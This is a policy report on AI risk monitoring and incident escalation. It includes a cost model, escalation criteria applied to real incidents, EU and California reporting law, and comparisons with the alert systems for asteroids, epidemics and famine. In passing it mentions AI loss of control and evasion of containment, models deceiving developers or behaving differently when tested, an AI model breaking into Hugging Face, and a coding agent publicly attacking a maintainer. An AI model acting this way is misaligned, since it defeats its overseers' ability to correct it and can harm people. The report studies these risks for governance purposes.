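A simple calculation shows when monitoring is better than acting immediately. All the figures are invented, and the units could be billions of dollars. Let *p* be the chance that a danger is real and *L* the loss if nobody prevents it. Monitoring costs *M*, and a response after a warning costs *R*. If there is no danger, there is still a chance *f* of a false alarm that sets off the same response. Finally, *q* is the chance that monitors see a real danger and that others act on the warning in time. The expected cost of monitoring is

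*M + p[qR + (1 − q)L] + (1 − p)fR.*

Acting now costs *C* whether or not the danger is real, and removes a share *e* of the loss. Its expected cost is

*C + p(1 − e)L.*

Suppose the chance of danger is 2% and the loss would be 10,000. Monitoring costs 1, a response after a warning costs 100, and the false-alarm rate is 10%. Doing nothing has an expected cost of 0.02 × 10,000 = 200. Acting now costs 100 and removes 90% of the loss, so its expected cost is 100 + 0.02 × 1,000 = 120.

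If monitors spot a real danger in time 90% of the time, and governments act on 90% of those warnings, then *q* is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. The expected cost of monitoring is then 1 + 0.02 × (81 + 1,900) + 0.98 × 10, or about 50, which is much lower than that of acting now. If the monitors are just as good but governments act on only 20% of their warnings, *q* falls to 18% and the expected cost rises to about 175. The two policies have the same expected cost when *q* is about 46%, which, with monitors this good, would require governments to act on roughly half of the warnings.

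The response also depends on how likely the danger is. Even when *q* is 81%, acting now has the lower expected loss once the chance of danger exceeds about 9%. When *q* is 18%, the threshold is about 1.2%. Between those two thresholds, people who agree on the chance of danger can still disagree about what to do because they differ on whether governments would heed a warning.

Some of the formula's omissions change the answer. It assumes that a timely response prevents the whole loss, although acting now prevents only 90%. If a timely response also prevented 90%, the break-even point would rise from 46% to about 51%. The formula also counts only the cost of the unnecessary response to each false alarm, whereas Mengesha's point about credibility implies that a false alarm could also lower *q* for every later warning.

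A bigger omission is the chance that early action fails. Restricting AI early would require cooperation from many of the same governments and companies that might ignore a warning later. Suppose early action has only a 50% chance of success and everyone bears its cost either way. Its expected cost rises from 120 to 210, which is worse than monitoring with *q* at 18% and slightly worse than doing nothing. Early action would need about a 69% chance of success to beat monitoring at that value of *q*. Critics who say that nobody will act on a warning therefore have to explain why the same people would act without one. One possible answer is Byrnes's point that restraint is easier early.

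The calculation also treats monitoring and acting now as the only choices. If governments agreed beforehand on a trigger and the response to it, *q* might rise from 18% to 81%. With these figures, that increase would be worth about 125, more than the cost of acting now. Even expensive preparation could therefore be worthwhile, provided that governments kept to the agreement when the trigger was met.

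Average cost is a poor guide when the risk is extinction, because savings elsewhere cannot make up for losing everything. Many people would pay more than the expected loss to avoid it. The average also doesn't show how the cost is divided, which matters if one country bears most of the cost of a halt while every country benefits from the added safety. No one knows the real values of *p* and *q* for loss of control, so the formula is more useful for finding where people disagree than for choosing a policy.

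### Prevention, response and resilience

The calculation treats the loss as a single event that people either prevent or suffer. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), by Owen Cotton-Barratt, Max Daniel and Anders Sandberg, divides the path to extinction into stages. Prevention keeps a catastrophe from starting, response keeps it from growing to a global scale, and resilience keeps a global catastrophe from killing everyone. Extinction requires all three defences to fail, so its probability is the product of the chances of failure at each stage. If those chances were 20%, 50% and 10%, the risk would be 1%, and halving any one of them would halve the risk. The researchers concluded that it is usually best to invest substantially in all three defences.

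This classification separates engineered pathogens from loss of control, although the World Internet Conference's scheme puts both under safeguards before deployment. If safeguards on AI models fail to stop someone from releasing a pathogen, doctors can still detect the outbreak and slow it with vaccines, and isolated communities may escape it. An AI system that had escaped human control might resist containment and look for ways around each new defence. If it were capable enough, response and resilience would offer little protection. Nearly all the protection would have to come from prevention, so monitors would need to find the danger while the system was still under control.

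## Deciding when an AI incident needs an international response

Capability thresholds apply to a model before anything has gone wrong, but governments also need rules for incidents that have already begun. Most AI incidents concern one company or one country. A few need several governments to act together, and somebody has to identify those quickly, while the facts are still unclear.

*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) sets out criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response and applies them to real cases. The researchers come from Arcadia Impact, which runs an AI governance taskforce, and The Future Society, a policy organisation. They collected 27 possible criteria from AI laws, incident databases and the emergency rules of other industries, and kept eight. They dropped the attacker's intent,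 for example, because people handling an incident in its first hours rarely know it.

Each incident is assigned one of three outcomes. "Escalate" means governments should mobilise internationally. "Alert" means other countries should get information or help. "Discard" means no international response is needed, though national authorities may still need to do a lot.

### Eight questions in order

An assessor works through the criteria as a series of questions and stops when one of them settles the outcome.

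1. Did AI help cause the incident? If it clearly did not, the assessor discards the case. If the evidence is thin, the case stays open while investigators look for more.
2. Does an exclusion apply, such as one for military systems? The researchers propose no exclusions, so that no severe incident goes unseen.
3. Has an AI given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon? Has someone stolen the weights of a dangerous model, with no confirmation that the theft is contained? Has a developer lost the confirmed ability to correct or shut down its system? A yes to any of these means escalating at once.
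4. Does the incident belong to a pattern? Assessors look for related incidents in a recent period: about 30 days for a shared technical cause such as the same model, 60 for the same kind of use, and 90 for the same behaviour in different companies' models. They judge related incidents as one.
5. How bad is the harm? The assessor identifies the type of harm from a list of ten, then scores it on a five-level scale. Level 4 (severe) or 5 (catastrophic) in any one category means escalating.
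6. Is the harm crossing borders? The assessor escalates if it has occurred in two or more countries. If it is still spreading across a border, the assessor escalates when stopping it requires action abroad or when nobody can undo it, and otherwise issues an alert.
7. Will permanent damage in one country affect others, even though the incident has stopped spreading? If so, the assessor escalates.
8. Was it a near miss? If the harm would have reached level 4 or 5, and the same fault could affect other developers' systems or other countries, the assessor issues an alert. Otherwise the case ends there.

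Gomez and colleagues support escalating incidents that involve help with weapons, stolen model weights or loss of control before anyone is hurt. They give three reasons that apply together: there is little time to intervene, severe and perhaps irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see the whole course of events. A developer that discovers a theft of weights does not know what the thief will do with them, and the police who later investigate an attack may not know that a stolen model was involved. Waiting for proof could therefore leave no time to act. The International Health Regulations similarly require governments to report even a single case of smallpox.

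Some of these early reports will concern thefts that lead to little harm, since a thief may never manage to use the weights. That seems acceptable as long as the first response is to inform other governments and contain the theft.

The researchers also take a cautious approach to permanent damage, in which assessors start from the worst estimate the first reports allow and lower it as they learn more. For instance, if propaganda has contaminated a model's training data, engineers can block the source within days, but removing the effect may require retraining the model. It may take years to learn whether public trust has recovered.

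### Ten real incidents

The researchers applied the questions to ten documented incidents, then changed some of the facts to see when the outcome would change. Five incidents were escalated, two led to alerts and three were discarded.

| Incident | Outcome | What decided it |
|---|---|---|
| State-backed cyber-espionage using Anthropic's Claude | Escalate | Severity |
| Sexualised images of real people made with xAI's Grok | Escalate | Harm in several countries |
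| Exposed database of AI-agent accounts at the platform Moltbook | Alert | Near miss |
| Psychological harm among chatbot users | Escalate | Harm crossing borders |
| AI coding agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer | Alert | Hazard that could recur elsewhere |
| Alleged ricin plot in India | Discard | No established link to AI |
| Israeli targeting systems reportedly used in Gaza | Discard | Military exclusion |
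| School shooting in Canada by a user whose chats OpenAI had flagged | Discard | AI not a cause |
| Influence campaign funded by Russian military intelligence | Escalate | Severity of the linked incidents |
| Russian-linked effort to plant propaganda in AI training data | Escalate | Severity |

The variations show that a single fact can change the response. If investigators had confirmed that an AI helped the accused in India to make ricin, the case would have escalated immediately. At Moltbook, security researchers got into the database in under three minutes and found about 1.5 million access tokens, some for agents with permission to make payments. The platform secured the database within hours. If criminals had used the tokens to move money, the case would have gone from an alert to an escalation.

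Two of the three discards don't fit the written criteria well. The researchers excluded the Israeli targeting systems as military, although their second question excludes nothing. They estimated the severity of that case at 5, so it would have escalated under the written rule, making the totals six, two and two. In the ricin case, nobody knew whether the accused, a qualified doctor, had used AI at all, and the first question seems to require keeping such a case open. The researchers noticed both problems, and they suggest a way to refer military incidents to other bodies and ask whether the first question needs a "hold for investigation" status.

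Ten cases cannot cover the range of AI risks, and two of these overlap, because the attempt to contaminate training data was part of the wider Russian campaign. None resembles the later break-in at Hugging Face by one of OpenAI's models. The researchers wrote the criteria, chose the incidents and judged the outcomes themselves, and they acknowledge that other assessors might decide differently. They also had no agreed answers to check their results against. The test is good evidence of where the criteria are hard to apply, but it gives little idea of how many false alarms they would cause. Estimating that would require a much larger sample with many minor incidents.

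### A sudden attack and a growing pile of images

In September 2025 Anthropic detected that a hacking group linked to the Chinese state was using Claude to spy on critical infrastructure in several countries. The AI did most of the work of finding weaknesses and extracting data, and people stepped in only at key points. An assessor would be confident that AI was a cause. No weapon or stolen weights were involved, and Anthropic still controlled its model, so the case moves past the third question without being escalated. The researchers found no earlier pattern that it fit. They classed the harm as infrastructure damage and privacy, and the level 4 score they gave it for affecting critical infrastructure in more than one country decided the outcome at the fifth question.

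In the Grok incident of January 2026, thousands of users acting separately used xAI's image generator to make sexualised pictures of real people, including children, and posted them on X. At the peak they made about 6,700 an hour. Again, AI was clearly a cause and none of the conditions for immediate escalation applied. The fourth question was decisive because it allowed the researchers to treat the images as one incident. They scored the harm at level 3 in several categories, but the scale cannot combine scores across categories. The case escalated at the sixth question because regulators in twelve jurisdictions had opened investigations.

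Elsewhere in the study, the researchers put the combined harm from the images at level 4 or 5 and say the case was identified through the severity question. The outcome is the same either way, but if one team can score the same incident differently, so could two governments in a dispute. This is partly because the levels mostly describe tangible losses. They include no good measure of humiliation or distress, and an image of a child gets the same score as an image of an adult. Gomez and colleagues recommend raising the score when the victims are especially vulnerable.

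### What the law counts as an incident

The study compares its criteria with two laws. The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to any of four results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

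Providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, have to report such incidents, and so do providers of the most capable general-purpose models.

The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) created the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. Developers normally have 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident", which can be:

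- theft of or tampering with model weights that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion don't apply to every report, because one injury is enough if it results from stolen weights or loss of control. Gomez and colleagues cite section 1107 for these definitions. That section is in California's Labor Code, while the Act itself begins at section 22757.10 of the Business and Professions Code (BillTrack50, *CA SB53*, 2025).

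Both laws mostly require reports only after harm is confirmed. Suppose a spy steals a model's weights in March, and someone uses them in a fatal attack in November. California's clause on weights requires a report only once the theft has resulted in death or injury, and the developer may never learn that the theft led to the attack. California's clause on deception is better in this respect because it can apply before anyone is hurt. Europe's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI closes part of this gap by committing companies that sign it to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including stolen weights, within five days.

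The laws also treat each incident separately, and neither sets a period within which related incidents count together. If a faulty model cost two million people $600 each in separate incidents, the total would be $1.2 billion, but no single incident would come near California's limit. EU rules for financial firms, by contrast, require them to combine computer failures with the same root cause over six months. A similar rule for AI would need careful design. Analysts connected some parts of the Russian campaign months or years after they happened, when the 30-, 60- and 90-day periods in the researchers' own proposal would already have ended.

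Some thresholds are almost impossible to apply in an emergency. To decide whether an incident involves an "infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights", a developer would have to list the relevant obligations, work out what breaches each one, and find signs of a breach in its own data. A European bank with a computer failure answers much simpler questions, such as whether the failure affected more than 100,000 clients or lasted more than 24 hours. The researchers want officials to agree on measurable stand-ins for the legal terms before an incident occurs. They admit that this favours harms that are easy to count, so the legal definition would still be needed for cases these measures don't cover.

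The study describes the law as of April 2026, and the EU has since amended its Act. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the duties for high-risk systems in listed sensitive uses will start in December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those for AI in products already under EU safety law will start in August 2028. The reporting rule for high-risk systems will probably have little effect until these duties start. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), some of those reports will go to the EU's AI Office instead of national authorities, including reports on systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. A single office may spot a pattern that is hard to see when reports are split among many national authorities, but the new reporting provision still covers only serious incidents and has no rule for adding up smaller ones.

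The amendment deals with sexualised images more directly. It bans AI systems intended to make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images because they lack adequate safeguards. The ban applies to the system, so nobody has to add up the harm from individual images. It takes effect on 2 December 2026, about eleven months after the Grok incident.

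### Developers see the danger first

The OECD distinguishes an AI incident, which has caused harm, from an AI hazard, which could plausibly lead to one. Gomez and colleagues found that for most types of incident, only the developer can see the hazard, and developers have the least institutional reason to report it. A company can read its own logs and detect a theft from its own servers. Hospitals, police forces and courts see the injuries, usually without knowing what the model did beforehand. A company that reports a hazard before anyone is hurt may face bad publicity and new restrictions, and it may face no consequences if it stays silent.

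Before the Canadian shooting, OpenAI closed the shooter's account over violent activity but did not tell the police, because the case did not meet its internal threshold for a credible and imminent risk. The researchers use this to argue that a company can see a warning sign without being able to confirm the harm. But their criteria exclude the case because the AI did not cause the shooting, so adopting them would not have led to an earlier call to the police.

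Companies sometimes report incidents voluntarily. Anthropic publicised the espionage campaign itself, perhaps partly because catching spies reflects well on a company. But Anthropic had also developed the AI, detected the campaign and investigated it, and outside researchers could not check its main claims. Developers can also miss incidents. Three of the four linked incidents in the Russian campaign left no meaningful trace in any AI company's systems, and intelligence analysts, journalists and independent auditors had to connect them.

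The researchers conclude that reporting should be compulsory and should begin with what a developer can observe. Neither law now requires separate reports of near misses. Under the EU's Code of Practice, a company may attach information about them to a report on a serious incident, in some cases up to 60 days after resolving the incident. A duty to report hazards would be an improvement, but it would also give companies a reason not to look very hard for them. Inspections could help, and the amended AI Act lets the AI Office enter the premises of companies whose systems it supervises, examine their records and question their staff.

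### Harm without a starting date

Reporting rules work worst for ongoing conditions, because these have no single starting event to report. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or roughly 500,000 people, show signs of serious problems such as psychosis or mania. A study of 1.5 million conversations with Claude looked for interactions that could distort a person's beliefs, values or actions. It found severe potential for such distortion in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations and mild potential in roughly one in 50 to one in 70. These figures do not show how much harm the chatbots caused, since many of the users would have been unwell anyway.

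Because ChatGPT and Claude operate in many countries, assessors who apply the sixth question to such harms will always conclude that they should escalate. People soon stop treating a harm as an emergency if the emergency never ends, but if assessors drop the case, nobody will notice when the harm gets worse.

Gomez and colleagues borrow a method from finance. Banks expect some fraud every day, so they monitor losses against a normal level and escalate when losses exceed an agreed tolerance. For AI, developers and officials would first agree on what to count, then measure it continuously, and then decide how large or prolonged an increase must be to trigger a report. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado include non-consensual deepfakes among the harms that need such a baseline.

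Suppose a chatbot has 100 million weekly users. Over the past year, about 70 in every 100,000 of them, or 70,000 people, have shown signs of a mental health crisis each week. The rate normally stays between 66 and 74 per 100,000, and the company has agreed to report anything above 80. After an update to the model, the rate rises to 85. The company has to report the change, and investigators can start by asking what the update did.

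Outsiders could not detect this from the number of people affected. The update raises the weekly total from 70,000 to 85,000. But if the rate had stayed at 70 per 100,000 while the chatbot grew to 120 million users, the total would have been 84,000 with no change in the risk to each user. To tell the two situations apart, a regulator needs the number of users and the rate in earlier weeks, measured the same way throughout. If the company had improved its detection software, the measured rate could have risen without any change in users' health. Developers have published occasional snapshots, which are not enough to establish a baseline, and they use different definitions, so nobody can combine their figures.

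Resetting a baseline regularly can also let a gradual increase go undetected. If the company in the example reset its baseline every month, a rate that grew by 2% a month would never breach the tolerance, even though it would rise from 70 to about 113 in two years. Regulators would therefore need a fixed upper limit as well as a test for sudden changes.

The comparison with banking is limited because a bank usually learns of a fraud when a customer complains, and often loses money itself, whereas a chatbot developer has to infer distress from what people type and seldom finds out what happened to them afterwards. A normal rate is also not necessarily an acceptable one. In the example, 70,000 people a week would be in difficulty without triggering any report. Doctors and public authorities should help the company decide whether that is tolerable, but at present each developer in effect decides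 alone.

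## How warnings are tied to action for asteroids, epidemics and famine

Most of the triggers proposed for AI have not been tested in an emergency. Astronomers, health officials and famine analysts have worked with published rules for years, and each group has raised at least one serious alarm. In the cases below, the alarms came early enough to be useful, but the responses ranged from a few weeks of extra telescope time to months of delay while people starved.

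### An asteroid that will miss

The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) is a group of observatories and research centres that find asteroids and calculate their paths. It operates independently of the United Nations, which recommended its creation. NASA coordinates the network, and members contribute their own telescopes and staff. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG) advises on whether to send a spacecraft to study or deflect an asteroid. It brings together 20 space agencies, according to the Global Challenges Foundation.

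In 2017 the two bodies agreed on when each kind of response should begin.

| Response | Chance of impact | Size of asteroid | Time until impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAWN issues a warning | Over 1% | Over 10 metres | Any |
| Authorities on the ground start emergency planning | Over 10% | Over 20 metres | Within 20 years |
| SMPAG starts planning space missions | Over 1% | Over 50 metres | Within 50 years |

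SMPAG's *Recommended Criteria & Thresholds for Action for Potential NEO Impact Threat* explains the 1% threshold as a compromise between alarming people needlessly and warning them too late. Planning on the ground can wait until the impact probability reaches 10%, when astronomers have a better idea of which places are at risk. Space missions need more lead time, so SMPAG is supposed to start planning them at a lower probability.

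A NASA-funded telescope in Chile found the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024, two days after its closest approach to Earth. Three centres, one in California and two in Italy, separately calculated a chance of about 0.05% that it would hit Earth on 22 December 2032. Further observations usually bring such a figure down quickly, but this one kept rising, and a month later all three centres put it above 1%.

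On 29 January, the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) issued *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025), its first impact notice outside an exercise. The notice gave a 1.3% chance of impact, estimated the asteroid's size at 40 to 90 metres, and warned of possible blast damage up to 50 km away. It went to the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG) and to the UN's space office, which informed member states the next day. The estimated chance of impact peaked at 3.1% on 18 February and had fallen to 0.004% by 24 February. IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025) ended the alert.

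The estimate rose because astronomers were learning more. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose they know only that the asteroid will cross a line 100 Earth-widths long, with every point equally likely. If Earth is on that line, the chance of a hit is 1%. Better observations shorten the line to 32 Earth-widths with Earth still on it, so the chance rises to about 3%. The next observations rule out the part of the line that contains Earth, and the chance drops to zero. IAWN had said in its January notice that the figure might climb to tens of percent but would more likely fall back below 1%. That probably helped people see the fall as a result of better measurement rather than a mistake.

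The alert was not a false alarm in the sense used here, because it led to no costly action. Observers published more than 500 observations from at least 63 telescopes and other instruments, which cost little compared with evacuating a city or launching a spacecraft.

The threshold for planning space missions worked less well in its first test. 2024 YR4 met all three conditions, but on 5 February SMPAG decided that it was too early to recommend specific missions and that it would look again around the end of April. Even people with no commercial reason to delay thus treated an agreed trigger as optional the first time it applied. Borzych (2025), in *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 and the International Coordination*, a review for NASA, explains that the thresholds are guidance. NASA reasoned that waiting for better data would lose little time. That judgment turned out well,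 but there was less time to spare than it suggests. NASA engineers later worked out that a scouting mission could in theory have left in December 2025, but their lead analyst said that nobody can currently prepare one that fast.

The network also depends on very few people. In January 2025, wildfires forced most of NASA's orbit analysts in California to leave their homes, and for a time, according to Borzych, a colleague working from Idaho was the only person providing critical support. The centre that collects the world's asteroid observations doesn't have enough staff to operate around the clock. Two new observatories should find about ten times as many near-Earth objects as astronomers find now, so alerts will probably become more common.

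### The epidemic alarm of January 2020

The International Health Regulations bind 196 countries. National governments do most of the monitoring and report to the World Health Organization (WHO), whose total budget for 2026 and 2027 is $4.2 billion. A government has 48 hours to assess reports of an urgent event, and must then notify WHO within 24 hours if the event may be an international emergency.

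Governments must always report four diseases: smallpox, polio caused by the wild virus, SARS, and human influenza of a new subtype. For other events, WHO has governments ask four questions:

- Is the effect on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread internationally?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

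Answering yes to two of the questions is enough to require a report. A cluster of severe pneumonia with no known cause would qualify on the first two, before anyone knew whether it could spread from person to person.

The fourth question also shows why a government might not report an outbreak, since doing so can reduce its trade and tourism. The regulations therefore let WHO use unofficial reports and ask the government to verify them. WHO's director-general then consults an emergency committee of outside experts, decides whether to declare an international emergency, and issues recommendations, which governments do not have to follow.

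WHO staff learned of unexplained pneumonia in the Chinese city of Wuhan on 31 December 2019, from a notice the local health authority had posted online. Days later, police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues about the disease. WHO's emergency committee met on 22 and 23 January but could not agree on whether to recommend declaring an international emergency. It met again on 30 January and supported a declaration, which the director-general made that day. At that point, there were fewer than 100 confirmed cases and no known deaths outside China.

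An independent panel that WHO set up at its members' request concluded in 2021 that the outbreak had probably met the criteria by 22 January, about a week before the formal alarm. But many governments lost more time afterwards, and the panel called February 2020 a lost month. WHO had told governments to prepare to find and isolate cases and trace contacts, and had advised against travel restrictions. Many imposed restrictions anyway and did little to expand testing or hospital supplies. South Korea, by contrast, approved a commercial test on 4 February and was soon testing thousands of people a day. Italy discovered a large outbreak in Lombardy on 21 February and locked down the whole country less than three weeks later.

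WHO's declaration had only one level, so the same words covered Covid-19 and outbreaks that never came close to stopping the world economy. In June 2024 governments amended the regulations to add a higher level, the pandemic emergency. It applies when an infectious disease:

- is spreading widely across several countries, or is at high risk of doing so;
- is overwhelming health systems, or is at high risk of doing so;
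- is causing substantial social and economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so;
- requires a rapid international response that involves all parts of government and society.

The amendments also create a committee to help countries carry out the regulations and a mechanism to help poorer countries pay for doing so. WHO (2024) gave most governments until 19 July 2025 to opt out. The United States opted out, and the amendments took effect for most other countries that September. The new alert level may get more attention from presidents and finance ministers. But WHO's recommendations remain advice, so governments could still legally fail to act on them, as in February 2020.

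### Eleven months of warnings in Somalia

Two organisations do most of the international monitoring of famine. The Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), a partnership of UN agencies, charities and governments, rates hunger on a five-phase scale. The US-funded Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET) forecasts crises up to nine months ahead. According to the Texas broadcaster KVIA, FEWS NET has full-time staff, while volunteers carry out the IPC's country analyses. Michigan Public (2025) reported that the FEWS NET contract cost about $64 million in 2024, and quoted a former American aid chief who put US humanitarian spending at $15 billion a year. On those figures, the forecasts cost about 0.4% as much as the aid they help to direct.

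Phase 5 of the scale includes famine, which FEWS NET (2024) defines by three conditions in an area: at least 20% of people face an extreme lack of food, at least 30% of children under five are acutely malnourished, and at least two people in every 10,000 die each day from starvation or from malnutrition and disease. A committee of up to six experts reviews the evidence, but the IPC leaves any formal declaration to governments and others, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. Save the Children's *What Is Famine* notes that a declaration places no binding obligation on the UN or its members.

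By the time an area meets this definition, many people have already died. The definition is useful for confirming a famine, but preventing one requires acting on the forecasts.

The famine forecasts for Somalia were good. FEWS NET's *When early warning is not enough* (2012) describes 11 months of warnings before the UN declared famine on 20 July 2011, including a specific famine warning in March. Over those months, FEWS NET and a UN food-monitoring unit issued 78 bulletins and gave more than 50 briefings to aid agencies and donors. Early in the crisis, agencies could have given families cash, or bought their livestock before the animals weakened and lost their value. But donors barely responded to the warnings. *Famine Early Warning and Early Action* (Bailey, 2012) puts total funding at $309 million on the day of the declaration and $625 million a month later. Donors gave more in the month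 after the declaration than in the seven months before it.

The 2010–2012 food crisis in Somalia caused about 258,000 excess deaths, 133,000 of them among children under five. ENN's *Mortality in Somalia during food insecurity and famine (2010-2012)* adds that deaths began to rise in late 2010, well before the relief effort got under way.

Bailey, who interviewed donors, aid workers and forecasters, attributes the delay mainly to the risks officials faced if they acted early. If a forecast gives a 60% chance of famine, an official who releases money at once has a 40% chance of having to explain why it went to a disaster that never happened, and the decision is easy to trace to that official. If the official waits and famine comes, every other donor shares the blame. Donors also feared that al Shabaab, the armed group that controlled the worst-affected areas, would seize their aid. They had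 halved aid to Somalia in the three years before the famine.

Somalia had also been in crisis for so long that another warning did not stand out. One aid worker told Bailey that "the map of Somalia is painted red every year". People who had stopped reacting to the constant hunger there were slow to notice that it was getting much worse.

Earlier funding would not have saved everyone, because aid workers could not reach many of the people who needed help. Chatham House's *Managing Famine Risk* accepts this but concludes that donors and agencies could have done far more. It also notes that they responded fairly quickly to warnings in the Sahel a year later, and attributes this largely to shame over Somalia. Somalia came close to famine again in 2022, but received $2.38 billion that year, which probably helped to prevent one. Famine warnings can therefore work, but how well seems to depend on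 donors' politics and on how recently donors failed to respond. Reuters' *Parts of Somalia face famine risk for first time since 2022* (2026) put Somalia's funding for 2026 at only $160 million by mid-May.

The monitoring itself has also proved fragile. In early 2025 the American freeze on foreign aid took FEWS NET offline for the first time in its history. Some of its work resumed in mid-April and its website returned at the end of June, according to NPR (2025). In the summer of 2026 it stopped reporting on Somalia, Afghanistan and Yemen, where the United States had cut aid. In NPR's *Whatever happened to the U.S. famine alert system that Trump shut down* (2026), Jeremy Konyndyk, a former American aid official, said the reports would amount to "documenting the damage of their own decisions". The State Department said that coverage had always varied with need, access, cost and policy priorities,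 and promised that reporting on all three countries would resume in September.

Konyndyk may be wrong about the motive, but a government that pays for both the warnings and the response has a conflict of interest. The IPC has many backers and kept reporting on Somalia throughout. In November, IPC's *SOMALIA* (2026) found that displaced people around the city of Baidoa were no longer at risk of famine, because the severe flooding that analysts had feared did not happen.

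### When a warning leads to action

Four conditions help to explain why the responses differed so much. The last column of the table applies them to frontier AI.

| | Asteroids | Epidemics | Famine | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can monitors measure the danger? | Yes, and more precisely with each observation | Poorly in the first weeks, then well | Yes, often months ahead | Some abilities, but loss of control only poorly |
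| Does anyone gain by hiding it? | Hardly anyone | Governments that fear losing trade | Governments with a record to protect | Developers, and states that want to lead |
| Is the response affordable? | Observation is cheap, deflection is not | Cheap early, ruinous late | Yes, for rich donors | Testing and security are, a long halt may not be |
| Is acting a duty? | No | Reporting is, responding mostly is not | No | Some reporting is, joint action is not |

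Three cases cannot prove a general rule, but Somalia shows that good measurement is not enough to ensure a timely response. Forecasters measured the danger well and donors could afford to respond, yet the main response came after the famine had begun. The asteroid alert suggests that a duty to act matters less when the other conditions hold. No one was obliged to observe 2024 YR4, but doing so was cheap and no one had a reason not to.

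These hazards also differ in whether the people who can act are themselves in danger. Bailey's *Managing Famine Risk* finds that those best able to prevent a famine are at best weakly accountable to those who would starve. A donor government can ignore a famine warning without risking its own citizens' lives. In the worst AI cases, leaders who ignored a warning about loss of control would be in danger themselves. That does not guarantee they would act, since leaders were also in danger from COVID-19 and still wasted February 2020. Fraud and psychological harm among chatbot users are closer to famine, because the victims have little influence over the companies that could help them.

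AI only partly meets the condition on measurement. When the estimated impact probability for asteroid 2024 YR4 peaked, the three centres put it at 3.1%, 2.8% and 2.3%, all clearly above the threshold. More observations were bound to settle the matter, since watching an asteroid does not change its path. AI testers may disagree about whether a model is dangerous at all, and more testing may not settle it, because developers keep changing their models and a model may behave differently when it detects a test.

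A dangerous AI model, like an epidemic, seems much easier to conceal than an asteroid. Anyone with a good enough telescope can check an asteroid's position, and an independent astronomer in Japan helped to confirm 2024 YR4 within hours of its discovery. Usually only the developer can examine an unreleased AI model. Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* suggests that national AI institutes could assess risks and report to the UN's new scientific panel on AI, much as governments report on epidemics to WHO, but warns that these reports may be late, incomplete or of uneven quality. When a government fails to report an outbreak, WHO can partly make up for this by reading local news and listening to doctors, because outbreaks fill hospitals. A dangerous model on a company's servers leaves far fewer traces, so a similar system for AI would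 also need inspectors or protected whistleblowers.

The burden of responding to a warning about AI depends on the measure. Extra testing and better security impose a small burden, like extra telescope time for tracking an asteroid, so governments could require them on weak evidence. A long halt to frontier development is more like a national lockdown, but with the added problem that a country that doesn't take part may gain a lead. Donors in 2011 delayed famine aid even though acting early was cheaper and no rival would have gained from it. Governments considering a halt would have stronger reasons to wait.

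California and the European Union require developers to report some incidents, mostly after harm has occurred, but no treaty obliges governments to restrict a model when a test goes badly. Nearly all states have agreed to report outbreaks within a day of assessing them, while none of the warning systems for asteroids, epidemics and famine forces a government to act on an alarm. This suggests that states would accept a duty to report dangerous AI findings before a duty to act on them, and a reporting duty looks achievable. A treaty that required an automatic halt would go beyond what states have agreed to for any of the three older dangers. The Montreal Protocol did impose binding limits, but on a danger that was already known.

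Bailey proposes releasing money in stages to make action more likely without forcing donors to pay for everything at the first warning. An early warning would release a small sum for planning and for measures that would be useful even without a famine. Larger sums would follow at agreed points as the evidence grew stronger. His later report also supports an African insurance scheme that pays governments when rainfall measurements reach a set level, so the money does not depend on a minister's decision during a crisis.

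Anthropic's planned "regulatory ladder" would apply much the same idea to AI. Computing power is probably the closest equivalent to the rainfall measurement, but a large training run is a much less reliable sign of danger than a failed rainy season.

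## How AI monitoring bodies are organised and paid for

At least seven bodies now collect evidence about the risks of AI, most of them less than four years old. AI has nothing as settled as the asteroid network or the epidemic rules.

| Body | Staff and money | Legal basis | Unreleased models | What it can do about a danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Over 100 technical staff; £66m a year, with £120m more promised | None of its own; part of a ministry | Tests them if companies agree | Tell companies, ministers or the public |
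| US centre (CAISSI, until recently CAISI) | Under a third of the British staff; $10m a year plus a loan | None of its own; part of the Commerce Department | Tests them if companies agree | Brief officials; it has stopped publishing its findings |
| EU AI Office | Over 125 staff in 2025 | AI Act | Can demand access to models on the EU market | Demand fixes, fine the developer, or order a model off the market |
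| UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | 40 experts | General Assembly resolution | No access | Publish a yearly assessment |
| International AI Safety Report | Over 100 contributing experts | Mandate from a 2023 summit | No access | Publish an assessment of existing research |
| OECD incident monitor | Run by OECD staff | Part of the OECD | No access | Publish counts of reported incidents and hazards |
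| METR | Small non-profit that relies on donations | None | Sees what companies choose to show it | Publish what its agreements allow |

Only the EU AI Office can give a company orders, so it is a regulator as well as a monitoring body. The others depend on public material or on what companies and governments choose to show them.

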